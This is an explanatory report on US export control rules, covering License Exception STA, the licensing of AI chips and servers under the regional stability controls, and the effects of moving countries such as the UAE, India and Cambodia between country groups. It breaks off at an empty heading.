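License Exception APR (Additional Permissive Reexports) lets companies in certain countries reexport many US goods without a BIS license. Paragraph (a) allows some reexports from A:5 countries to countries that are not eligible for STA. Without a ban on using APR for goods received under STA, a company could forward those goods to an ineligible country, where the new recipient would not have promised anything.

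The 2010 proposal blocked only paragraph (a). BIS then noticed that this left a gap, because paragraph (b) allows reexports to most of the STA countries and does not require the seller to notify the recipient. A French company could have received an item from a German one under paragraph (b), without learning that the item had first left the United States under STA, and then reexported it under paragraph (a). The final rule therefore blocks both paragraphs.

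### Technology and software

STA has a simpler procedure for releasing technology or source code to a foreign national within one country. Suppose a US company in Texas shows a Japanese engineer controlled design data for a laser. If STA covers the data, the company doesn't need to supply an ECCN, get a consignee statement or send a shipment notice. It has to tell the engineer in writing that the EAR limit further disclosure, and both must keep a copy of the notice. A nondisclosure agreement can serve as the notice if its limits are at least as strict as those in the EAR and never expire.

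Sending the same data electronically to Japan is an ordinary export, so the company needs the ECCN and the consignee statement but not the log or the shipment notice. BIS's *Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations for the Use of License Exceptions* (2017) explains that logging every export would be impractical because a single call between engineers in two countries can include dozens or hundreds of them.

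### An example with two buyers

Suppose a company in Ohio makes a cargo drone that can carry 50 kilograms for 400 kilometers and stay in the air for five hours. A delivery company in Germany wants ten of them.

The drone is in ECCN 9A012 and is controlled for national security because of its endurance, for missile technology because of its range, and for anti-terrorism. Only the first two controls require a license for Germany. STA covers the national security control under the general permission for A:5, and the missile technology control under the 2026 provision because the drone cannot carry 500 kilograms. The Ohio company also checks that the buyer is not on a restricted list and that the company itself knows of no prohibited use.

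The Ohio company then sends the German buyer the ECCN, and the buyer returns a signed statement with the six undertakings. When the drones ship, the Ohio company enters the code "STA" in the government's electronic export filing, notifies the buyer in writing and records the shipment in its log. If the buyer later orders ten more of the same drone, the existing statement still covers the order, and the Ohio company only has to make a new filing, send a new notice and add a log entry.

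A year later the German company sells four of the drones to an offshore operator in Norway. US law treats this as a reexport, although no American company is involved. The German company can't use APR because the drones arrived under STA, but it can use STA because Norway is in A:5. It passes on the ECCN, gets a statement from the Norwegian operator, sends a notice with the shipment and keeps its own log. It doesn't need to contact BIS, but it must follow German and EU export law.

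The result would be different with other buyers:

- If the second buyer were also in Germany, the sale would normally need no US authorization and no new statement.
- If the buyer were in Singapore, the German company would need a BIS license or another exception. Singapore is in A:6, and the narrow permission doesn't cover the missile control.
- If the buyer were in Kenya, which is in neither group, STA would be unavailable for any item.

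### Extra limits on military items

The "600 series" consists of military items on the Commerce Control List, many of which BIS began taking over from the State Department in October 2013. Their ECCNs have a 6 as the third character, as in 9A610 for military aircraft and their parts. STA can cover these items only for A:5 countries, and several more conditions apply.

The items must ultimately be for the armed forces, police, customs, fire service or a similar agency of an A:5 government, or for the US government. Companies in A:5 countries can handle them to build, maintain or repair equipment for those users. The rules also provide for items returning to the United States and for end uses that the US government has separately authorized. Individuals who receive the items must be nationals of an A:5 country or the United States.

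BIS calls the obligation to get the item to an eligible end user "completing the chain". The obligation continues through any number of transfers within a country, and even after a manufacturer builds the item into a foreign product that is no longer subject to the EAR. If a British contractor receives a US aircraft part under STA and installs it in a jet for the Royal Air Force, the chain is complete. If the jet goes to Saudi Arabia instead, the part needs another authorization. The requirement does not apply to ordinary dual-use goods or to the satellite and spacecraft items in the "9x515" ECCNs.

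For an exporter to use STA, the purchaser, any intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user must all have appeared on an earlier US license or similar approval. BIS added this requirement to keep out front companies. A new customer therefore usually needs a license for its first purchase and can use STA after that.

Whole aircraft, warships, ground vehicles and some other finished products can ship under STA only after someone asks BIS to make that model eligible and the Commerce, Defense and State Departments all agree. The departments consider whether the product gives the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and whether countries other than close allies already sell something similar. Military drones in 9A610.a must go through the same process.

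Exporters cannot use STA for "600 Series Major Defense Equipment" if the contract includes more than $25 million of it. The cap applies only to that category, so they can still use STA for a larger contract for ordinary spare parts.

In its statement, a buyer of 600 series items must also acknowledge the end-user limits and, unless it is an A:5 government, agree to let US officials check on the items. Buyers of 9x515 items make the same promise about checks.

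Exporters selling directly to an A:5 military can usually avoid all this paperwork. BIS's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014) explains that License Exception GOV covers the same items for the same customers without requiring a consignee statement. STA is more useful when the sale to the military goes through a contractor.

### How BIS checks compliance

BIS says it routinely conducts end-use checks abroad on items that left the United States under STA. If the buyer has reexported an item, or transferred it under STA, officials ask to see the next recipient's statement. A missing statement is a violation, and BIS can take action against the foreign company as well as a US exporter that did not complete the paperwork. In the example above, the German company would have to produce the Norwegian operator's statement.

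BIS can conduct end-use checks on anything subject to the EAR, including goods shipped as NLR, so STA does not expose a buyer to a new kind of inspection.

BIS also reviews exporters' filings from its own offices. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, BIS conducted 65 remote compliance reviews in one year, up from one previously, and 18 of them concerned the use of STA. BIS picked companies with apparent errors in their export filings so that it could advise them. Because the number is small and BIS chose companies this way, the reviews are weak evidence of how many STA users comply.

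### How much exporters use STA

When BIS created STA, it expected exporters to use it in almost every case where it was available. In 2023, BIS wrote that use had grown since 2011 but that STA "remains persistently underutilized". In fiscal year 2022, 10 percent of the license applications it reviewed were for transactions that already qualified for STA, including 26 percent of applications for 600 series items.

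The best published figures on the value of STA exports cover military items. From October 2013 to June 2023, BIS (2023) counted $53.6 billion in US exports of 600 series items:

| Authorization | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BIS license | $26.5 billion | 49.5% |
| STA | $6.9 billion | 12.8% |
| License Exception RPL (servicing and replacement parts) | $5.3 billion | 9.9% |

The remainder went under other exceptions or as NLR. Exports under STA averaged about $700 million a year. An earlier edition of these statistics from BIS (2023) put the STA total at $6.4 billion through the end of 2022, so exporters sent roughly another $500 million under STA in the first half of 2023.

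STA's share looks low given that more than half of these items, worth about $29.6 billion, went to eight countries that were in A:5 throughout the period: Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Germany, Australia, Italy and Spain. STA could not have covered all of that trade, because most 600 series exports to Canada need no license and direct sales to the other countries' militaries can use License Exception GOV. The share of license applications that already qualified for STA is better evidence of underuse, because it counts only cases in which exporters chose the slower route of applying for a license.

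Civilian items are harder to assess. BIS's *2020 Statistical Analysis of U.S. Trade with the World* reports $14.3 billion in exports under BIS license exceptions that year, more than twice the $6.5 billion under BIS licenses, but that total includes many exceptions besides STA. BIS used to publish separate reports on STA. The last one listed in BIS's *ECR Analysis*, an archived list from 2020, covers use through December 2016. A researcher could calculate more recent figures from the Census Bureau's *Data by Export Control Classification Number*, which has quarterly files by ECCN, country and license type through 2024.

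BIS has offered some explanations for the low use of STA. The APR ban leads some foreign buyers to insist on a license, because goods that arrive under a license are easier to move between their facilities in different countries. The prior-approval condition also discourages companies from using STA to share 600 series technology with foreign staff. Once a company has obtained a license for an employee, it has little reason to switch to STA. In fiscal year 2022 BIS approved more than 60 such licenses for nationals of A:5 countries who would otherwise have qualified for STA. These explanations are plausible, but BIS was not sure they were complete and asked the public for others.

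In December 2023 BIS proposed to lift the APR ban for reexports among most A:5 countries, drop the prior-approval condition for technology shared with foreign staff, and put all the exclusions in the ECCNs. The August 2026 text of section 740.20 has none of these changes.

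## When an AI chip or server needs a license, an exception or neither

A German company can buy an Nvidia H100 without a US license because the regional stability (RS) license requirement for AI chips does not apply to Germany. The chip ships as NLR (no license required), not under STA. Germany is in A:5, the country group STA is meant for, and STA covers RS controls, which are the main controls on AI chips. But an exception can only lift a license requirement that exists, so STA is not used here, and the buyer signs no consignee statement and the seller keeps no STA log.

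Where the requirement applies, STA rarely helps. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and in neither of the groups that can use STA. Singapore, which BIS added to the chip rule by name in November 2026, is in A:6, but STA covers only national security controls for that group. The UAE is the only A:5 country that faces the requirement, under a separate clause that exempts recipients BIS has approved. STA's coverage of RS controls is useful for other goods, such as military parts, but does almost nothing for AI chips.

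### The regional stability rule for chips

The license requirement is in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), since November 19, 2026 it has covered advanced computing items going to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. It also covers the UAE and the five countries BIS named. The separate headquarters rule covers Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

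Japan is in none of the three D groups, so the RS license requirement does not apply to it. Vietnam is in D:1 and not in A:5 or A:6, so an H100 shipped there needs a license.

The rule applies to shipments "to or within" these countries, so a Saudi data center that received H100s under a license needs a new authorization to sell them to another Saudi company, unless the license already allows the sale. A German owner generally needs no authorization to resell its H100s inside Germany.

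The eCFR's *Regional stability* shows that the requirement also covers software and technology for these chips, but not deemed exports. Under this rule, a US chip designer can show a Vietnamese engineer in Texas the production data for a 3A090 chip without a license, but would need one to email the same file to Vietnam. Other controls on the data can still apply in both cases.

### How the requirement spread and shrank

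BIS created the chip controls to target China and phased them in between October 7 and October 21, 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, on the change in thinking behind them. The old policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, but Sullivan said the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. BIS extended the license requirement to Macau a few months later. The requirement did not yet depend on whether a destination was in Country Group D:4 or A:5, and neither Saudi Arabia nor Germany was subject to it.

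Over the next year, BIS saw Chinese companies use third countries to obtain or access the restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS responded in October 2023 by tying the license requirement to D:1, D:4 and D:5, effective November 17. The new requirement covered 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were among those newly covered. The same change introduced the exclusion for A:5 and A:6 countries, so membership in A:5 began to affect whether a chip needs a license.

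The country groups were an imprecise way to identify diversion routes. Chips bound for ordinary buyers in Malaysia and Singapore were not subject to the license requirement until BIS added both countries by name three years later.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement worldwide for the more powerful products, those in 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the matching ".z" entries. The less powerful ".b" products stayed under the group-based rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until May 15, 2025.

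The rule came with new ways around its own requirement:

- **License Exception AIA** (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) was for recipients in a short list of favored countries.
- **License Exception LPP** (Low Processing Performance) was for small orders. BIS set the limit at 26.9 million TPP a year, which is about 1,700 H100s for one recipient.
- **Data Center Validated End User** status was for data center operators that BIS had vetted in advance.

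The favored list, in Supplement No. 5 to part 740, had eighteen foreign destinations. Seventeen were in A:5, which then had 37 members, and the other was Taiwan, which is in A:6. The list left out the other twenty A:5 countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Portugal and India. A Polish company could have received a controlled laser under STA, but it would have needed a license or validated status for a large order of H100s.

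Even a buyer in a listed country such as Germany would have gone from NLR, which has no conditions to meet, to License Exception AIA, which has several. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also told cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if they were helping to train one of the most advanced models for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries.

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It did not amend the regulations, so for the next eighteen months section 742.6 still contained a worldwide license requirement for an H100, which BIS applied by country group. In July 2026, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it was enforcing the worldwide paragraph only for D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations outside A:5 and A:6, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

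During that period, an H100 could go to Germany as NLR because of a press release, while the regulations themselves allowed this for a less powerful 3A090.b chip. An exporter who read only the Code of Federal Regulations would have concluded that the H100 needed a license or License Exception AIA.

The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. This mattered to exporters because relying on an agency's promise not to enforce a regulation gives them less protection than relying on the regulation.

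Companies were also unsure how much BIS had suspended. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the older group-based and headquarters requirements for the more powerful chips into its worldwide paragraph, so suspending that paragraph could be read as suspending them too. BIS said in May 2026 that the headquarters requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so non-enforcement of the newer rule did not affect it.

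BIS had promised to replace the rule, but on July 14, 2026, its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to do so, according to Morgan Lewis. Four months later BIS formally rescinded the worldwide requirement, along with AIA, LPP and the data center program.

BIS kept two parts of the old framework, License Exception ACM for manufacturers and the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for chips. A&O Shearman reports that goods already in transit on the publication date had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

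The November rescission changed nothing in practice for most A:5 countries, because their buyers had already been receiving chips with no license required (NLR), but it brought the legal text back in line with what BIS was doing. The review policy for the group-based countries is also close to the 2023 policy, and BIS presumes approval for the UAE as it does for D:1 and D:4 countries.

### The few exceptions for group D destinations

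An exporter whose chip needs a license would normally look in part 740 for an exception. Section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) rules out all but the exceptions it names when advanced computing items are shipped to a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country that is not also in A:5 or A:6. The same limit applies to shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the companies are located. BIS added the company rule in April 2024.

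The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists nine permitted exceptions as of July 9, 2026. The next day BIS added a separate paragraph to section 740.2 limiting STA in the UAE. The November rule then abolished AIA, which leaves these eight:

| Exception | Use for advanced computing items |
|---|---|
| NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) | Certain chips and computers for D:5 countries, Macau and companies headquartered there, after notice to BIS |
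| ACA (Advanced Computing Authorized) | The same products for D:1 and D:4 countries, without notice |
| TMP | Items going abroad temporarily for inspection, testing, calibration or repair |
| RPL | Replacement parts and servicing for equipment already lawfully exported |
| GOV | Items for US government agencies and personnel |
| TSU | Software and technology for operating equipment, and software updates that fix errors |
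| HBM | Some high-bandwidth memory |
| ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing) | Items that private companies outside D:5 countries and Macau receive in order to develop, produce or store them |

NAC and ACA are the only two exceptions on the list that cover ordinary commercial sales to a final user. BIS introduced NAC in October 2023 and split ACA off from it in April 2024. BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* states that both exclude products that are designed or marketed for data centers and also meet the 3A090.a thresholds. This rules out the H100 and nearly every other leading AI processor.

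That leaves two kinds of chip that can ship under ACA. The first is a powerful chip not made for data centers, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which a shop in Riyadh can receive under ACA even though it is in 3A090.a. The second is a data-center chip that reaches only the 3A090.b limits. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 500 square millimeters can go to Riyadh under ACA, but one with the same TPP and a die of 300 square millimeters is in 3A090.a and needs a license.

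Selling the same RTX 4090 to a shop in Shanghai takes longer. According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), a seller using NAC notifies BIS through its online licensing system and waits 25 days for an answer. Both exceptions also require a written purchase order. Because the wait gives BIS a chance to look at each sale, NAC works more like a quick license application, though it is formally a standing permission.

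A company that assembles servers in a D:4 country may be able to receive H100s under License Exception ACM to build into its products, but a cloud company in the same country cannot use ACM to get chips for running its own business. No exception covers an operator in Riyadh that wants H100s for its own data center, so it needs a license.

STA's absence from the list does not affect that operator, because STA is not available for exports of any item to Saudi Arabia. It matters more for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany. Germany is an A:5 country and STA covers RS controls, so the subsidiary's supplier could otherwise try to argue that STA lifted the RS requirement. The absence of License Exception ENC, which covers encryption products, has a much wider effect. Exporters can use ENC in most of the world, including D:4 countries, so a Saudi bank can usually receive an ordinary server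 with encryption under it. ENC is not available if the server contains H100s.

### One chip and one server, each going to Germany and to Saudi Arabia

A bare H100 in 3A090.a has two reasons for control, RS and anti-terrorism (AT). An eight-H100 server in 5A002.z, the ".z" paragraph for encryption hardware, has those two plus national security (NS) and encryption (EI). Suppose that all the buyers are private companies with no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and that no restricted end use is involved. The table shows which controls require a license:

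| Reason for control | H100 to Germany | H100 to Saudi Arabia | Server to Germany | Server to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AT | No | No | No | No |
| NS | Not controlled | Not controlled | Yes | Yes |
| EI | Not controlled | Not controlled | Yes | Yes |
| How it ships | NLR | License | ENC | License |

**The chip to Germany.** The RS control does not require a license because Germany is not in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. The AT control requires one for only a handful of countries, and Germany is not among them. The exporter therefore ships the chip as NLR (no license required).

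A data-center chip in 3A090.a needs a license to go to Saudi Arabia under the regional stability (RS) control, because the country is in Country Group D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6. License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) is for D:4 countries, but it excludes these chips. The exporter has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with a presumption of approval.

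For the server shipped to Germany, the RS and AT controls again require no license. The NS and EI controls each require one for nearly every destination, including Germany. The exporter therefore needs an exception that covers both controls, and ENC does. Section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) does not block ENC here because Germany is outside the D groups.

The RS, NS and EI controls all require a license to send the server to Saudi Arabia. License Exception ENC could have removed the NS and EI license requirements for a server without AI chips, but section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) blocks its use for 5A002.z. The exporter therefore needs a license covering all three controls, and BIS has to consider the encryption and national security policies as well as the chip policy.

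A server's licensing can also depend on how the manufacturer classifies it. If its encryption qualifies as mass-market, the server belongs in 5A992.z, which has neither the EI nor the NS control. It can then go to Germany as NLR, like the bare chip. It still needs a license for Saudi Arabia, because the RS control depends on the processors inside.

Israel is exempt from the RS requirement through A:6, and the result for both products is the same as for Germany. Section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) has the same exclusion for A:6 countries, so the exporter of the encryption server can use ENC.

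### Why STA cannot replace ENC

STA would cover the NS control on the server going to Germany but not the EI control, and an exporter cannot combine STA for one control with a different authorization for the other. STA paperwork from the German buyer would therefore not make the shipment legal.

STA requires the exporter to collect a statement from each buyer and send it notices, while most of the work under ENC concerns the product. For many products, the manufacturer classifies the encryption itself and reports to BIS once a year. For more sensitive ones, it has to send BIS a classification request with technical details and usually wait 30 days before selling widely. The manufacturer can then sell the same model to many customers without asking any of them to accept STA's terms, though some products require regular sales reports.

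License Exception ENC has its own list of favored countries, in Supplement No. 3 to part 740, whose buyers get easier terms for some products. India is in Country Group A:5 but not on the ENC list, so an Indian buyer of an AI server can face no regional stability (RS) license requirement and still get less favorable encryption terms than a German buyer.

STA may be usable for some ".z" products without encryption. In April 2024 BIS put NS controls on the ".z" paragraphs, and Mondaq lists 3A001.z, an electronics entry, as an example under the lighter of the two NS columns. Most A:5 countries have no X in that column, so the product can ship to them as NLR. For an A:5 country with an X, STA could lift the NS license requirement if the parties met its conditions and no other control required a license.

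## What changes when a country moves between groups

If BIS moved Saudi Arabia from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 without conditions, an H100 could go to a data center in Riyadh with no license required (NLR). Today the seller has to apply to BIS for a license. Exporters could also use STA for many other controlled goods, and the missile-related limits that come with D:4 would no longer apply. BIS moved the United Arab Emirates between the same groups in July 2026 but kept the chip license requirement for most buyers there, so the UAE does not show what happens when a country moves without conditions.

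The table shows the usual route for six products before and after an unconditional move, assuming the buyer has no Chinese parent and no restricted user is involved.

| Item going to Saudi Arabia | Now, in D:3 and D:4 | After a move to A:5 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip (3A090.a) | License | NLR |
| Eight-H100 server with encryption (5A002.z) | License for three controls | License Exception ENC |
| Production data for an AI chip (3E001) | License | NLR, unless another control applies to the data |
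| Spare part for a Saudi air force jet (9A610), sold through a contractor | License | STA, if the parties meet the extra conditions for military items |
| Civilian cargo drone with a 250-kilometer range that can fly for five hours (9A012, controlled for national security) | License | STA |
| Ordinary electric motor that the seller knows is for building a Saudi drone with a 400-kilometer range | License | NLR |

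The chip, the chip data and the motor would ship as NLR because the license requirement would disappear. The buyer would sign nothing, and BIS would get no advance notice of the sale. The military part and the drone would still need authorization. The eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, for instance, requires a license to send most military parts to any country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. STA would lift that requirement in exchange for the consignee statement, notices and records.

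The server would no longer require a license for regional stability reasons, but it would still require one for national security and encryption reasons. License Exception ENC could lift both remaining requirements, because Saudi Arabia would no longer be one of the destinations where BIS bars the exception for AI servers.

A move to A:5 also affects the country's nationals abroad. When BIS added the UAE, it explained in the Federal Register that STA would cover deemed exports to UAE nationals as well as shipments. If Saudi Arabia joined A:5 without conditions, a company in Texas could use STA to show a Saudi engineer controlled laser designs without the license it now needs.

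### Leaving D:4 and joining A:5 have different effects

Saudi Arabia would no longer face the group-based license requirement for AI chips if it either left D:4 or joined A:5. Leaving D:4 would be enough because Saudi Arabia is in neither D:1 nor D:5. Joining A:5 would work even if it stayed in D:4, because the requirement excludes A:5 and A:6 countries. Israel is also in D:4 but is exempt through A:6.

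Most of the other effects depend on only one of the two steps. Leaving D:4 would end the special limits on goods and American help for Saudi rocket and drone programs, except the limits on systems for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which apply worldwide. It would also make several license exceptions more widely available for missile-controlled goods.

If Saudi Arabia joined Country Group A:5, it would become eligible for STA. Saudi chip designers could also seek the "authorized" status that Holland & Knight describes, which makes it easier for factories to ship their chips.

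BIS could therefore end the license requirement for a country's chip imports without making STA available for military parts, by removing the country from D:4 without making other changes. If BIS instead dropped Turkey from A:5 and changed nothing else, exporters could no longer use STA for Turkish buyers but could still send them H100s without a license (NLR), since Turkey is in no D group.

A downgrade can affect chips already in the country, because the license requirement covers transfers within a country as well as shipments to it. If BIS moved Turkey from A:5 to D:4, a Turkish company that had bought H100s when no license was required would need one to sell them to another Turkish company.

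### What a move leaves in place

Moving a country to a new group does not change its X's in the Commerce Country Chart. BIS has to amend the chart separately, which it did for India in 2018 but not for the UAE in 2026. The encryption control also still applies, since no country group removes it.

Rules about the buyer or the use also continue to apply. A Saudi subsidiary of a Chinese company would still need a license for an H100 under the headquarters rule, which has applied since November 2023, according to BIS's May 2026 guidance. So would a company on the Entity List or a Saudi data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

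The State Department separately licenses many weapons, including those that BIS never took over as "600 series" items. A:5 is a Commerce Department list, so joining it does not remove the need for a State Department license.

The goods would also stay under US jurisdiction after leaving the country. An H100 shipped to Riyadh as NLR (no license required) would still need a license for re-export to China or Vietnam.

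### How BIS moves a country

BIS moves a country between groups by publishing a rule that amends Supplement No. 1 to part 740. Its main authority for doing so is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1762 of that act exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual requirements to propose a rule, take public comments and delay the rule's effective date.

A move between groups can take effect quickly. The government posted the UAE rule for public inspection at 11:15 a.m. on July 10, 2026, and it took effect the same day. BIS classed the rule as "not significant" under the executive order on regulatory review. The Federal Register notice estimates only the effect on paperwork, at about 50 fewer license applications a year, saving $950.

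The same notice suggests that an upgrade saves exporters little paperwork. BIS estimates that submitting a license application takes about 30 minutes and using a license exception takes an hour and a half on average. Exporters gain mostly from avoiding the wait for a license and the risk of refusal.

The same legal exemption would apply to a rule reversing a move, so BIS could withdraw A:5 status as quickly as it granted it. This matters most to buyers with long projects, such as data center operators who plan to install chips over several years. Whether the old rules still cover goods already in transit depends on any transition period BIS includes.

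BIS can still ask for comments. It did so before adopting STA in 2011. For the November 2026 chip rule, it put the changes into effect first and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follows the State Department in deciding which countries belong to Country Group D:5. In August 2018, for example, BIS added South Sudan to the group to match a State Department action (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2018).

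BIS can now restrict chip exports to a country without moving it to another group. Under the November rule, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five already named as requiring a license, after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Singapore's buyers became subject to that requirement while the country stayed in A:6.

### India's upgrade in 2018

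BIS moved India from A:6 to A:5 on August 3, 2018, ten days before the Export Control Reform Act became law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) gave two main reasons. The United States had named India a Major Defense Partner, and India had joined three of the four international export control arrangements: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. BIS also described the move as part of a series of reforms the two governments had agreed on, partly to help India join the fourth arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

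India got more than a new place in the A:5 column. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India* lists three other changes:

- BIS added India to A:1, the Wassenaar column.
- It removed the license requirement for India under the lighter of the two national security controls, so goods with no other relevant control could ship as NLR.
- It ended a requirement to file export data for some crime control and regional stability items regardless of their value.

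The law firm expected aerospace, defense and other high-tech manufacturers to benefit most. It called India's access to the wide version of STA one of the most significant changes, because India had previously qualified only for the narrow version.

India's upgrade to A:5 had no effect on AI chips, which BIS did not control as a separate category until 2022. India still does not need A:5 status to avoid the chip license requirement, because it is not in any D group. Indian chip designers do not need it to qualify as "authorized" either, because India is in A:1. A:5 mainly gives India easier access to military items and other controlled goods.

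### The downgrade of Russia and Yemen in 2020

On February 24, 2020, BIS moved two countries in the other direction. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Tightens Licensing Policy for U.S. Exports to Russia and Yemen* (2020) reports that BIS cited national security and foreign policy concerns. According to Expeditors' *BIS Revises Country Group Designations for Russia and Yemen*, an account from a freight company, the changes were:

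| Country | Left | Joined | BIS's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A:2 and A:4 | D:2 and D:4 | Nuclear and missile proliferation |
| Yemen | B | D:1 | National security |

Exporters lost some license exceptions for both countries and needed licenses for more items. BIS also changed how it reviewed applications. Leaving Group B would by itself have made Yemen ineligible for GBS, LVS and TSR, the exceptions for less sensitive goods.

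Russia lost its places in A:2 and A:4 even though it belonged to the arrangements behind both columns, so membership does not protect a country from a downgrade.

A country group listing can gain new effects after BIS makes it. The 2020 moves came more than two years before the first AI chip controls, but a listing in either D:1 or D:4 now triggers the chip license requirement. Yemen's 2020 listing in D:1 alone would require a license for an H100 today, although BIS made it for other reasons. Russia's listing in D:4 would have the same effect, but Russia is now also in D:5, where BIS presumes that it will deny license applications.

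### Cambodia's removal from D:5 in 2026

Cambodia's move is the clearest official one of 2025 and 2026, apart from the UAE's. The State Department lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia in its regulations in November 2025, and KPMG (2026) reports that BIS released its own rule on February 3, 2026.

The State Department's and BIS's lists disagreed about Cambodia for about three months. Thompson Hine reports that BIS edited its table because the difference was confusing exporters. The State Department's list prevails, so exporters had a good argument that Cambodia had left D:5 even before that edit.

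Cambodia is still in D:1, which means that an H100 still needs a license. Under the chip rules now in force, however, its treatment is quite different from that of a D:5 country:

- BIS presumes approval of applications to send AI chips to D:1 countries, and generally presumes denial for D:5.
- High-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c can go to Cambodia as NLR if the end user and end use are not restricted.
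- Sellers of certain less powerful chips can use ACA, which requires no advance notice to BIS, instead of NAC.
- The headquarters rule no longer applies to Cambodian-owned companies in other countries, unless they have a parent in China or elsewhere in D:5 or Macau.

The benefits for other goods are more limited. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* notes that Cambodia remains subject to special rules on military and military-intelligence users, and that many transactions will still need a license.

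### Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and Syria

After meeting the Vietnamese leader To Lam in February 2026, President Trump said he would work to remove Vietnam from restricted lists, according to Reuters' *Trump meets Vietnam leader, vows to remove Hanoi from restricted lists* (2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council (2026), which represents American companies in the region, identifies the lists as D:1 and D:3. The council describes an intention to have agencies consider the change, not a decision to make it.

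The Bureau of Industry and Security's table still listed Vietnam in Group D in August 2026. In November the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 cited a Vietnamese business magazine's warning that the country remained in D:1 and still needed licenses for advanced chips (*越南未列美晶片新增管制名單*).

Vietnam's D:1 listing is the only one that matters for chips. If BIS removed it and did nothing else, an H100 could go to an ordinary Vietnamese company with no license required (NLR). Vietnam would still not be eligible for STA, because it would not be in A:5 or A:6. It would become eligible for GBS, LVS and TSR only if BIS also added it to Group B.

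That would fit poorly with the November 2026 rule, which requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion to China. A buyer in Vietnam would then face a lighter rule than buyers in those four countries. According to the Taiwanese report, Vietnam's large data centers are at an early stage and there is no specific record of large-scale diversion through them, which may explain why BIS did not name Vietnam. Demand could shift to Vietnam if the license requirement disappeared.

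BIS could respond by taking Vietnam out of D:1 and adding it to the list of named countries. Vietnamese companies would still need licenses for AI chips, but US-headquartered companies operating in Vietnam would not, provided their suppliers filed monthly reports. A&O Shearman describes this exemption for the five countries now on the list. The D:1 requirement has no such exemption, so even an American cloud company's data center in Vietnam needs a license today.

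Saudi Arabia was still in D:3 and D:4 in the August 2026 table. If BIS removed only the D:3 listing, chip licensing would not change.

Syria was still in several Group D columns and in E:1, the group for countries that support terrorism. Moving it would change less than moving Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, because Syria also has its own embargo rules outside the Commerce Country Chart. BIS would have to change those rules too before an H100 could be shipped to Syria as NLR (no license required).

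## The United Arab Emirates' move to Group A:5 in July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 (91 FR 43034). A company in an ordinary A:5 country can buy an H100 with no license required (NLR) and can receive many other controlled goods under STA. Most companies in the UAE still can't do either, because BIS reserved both benefits for recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740. BIS kept the chip license requirement for everyone else in the country.

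Before the move, the UAE was in Group B, with most of the world, so exporters could already use GBS, LVS and TSR there for less sensitive goods. But it was also in Group D:4, which had triggered the chip license requirement since November 2023. BIS presumed that it would approve applications, but *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that licensing could still take months, even for Microsoft and OpenAI, which planned data centers in the country.

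### Why BIS upgraded the UAE

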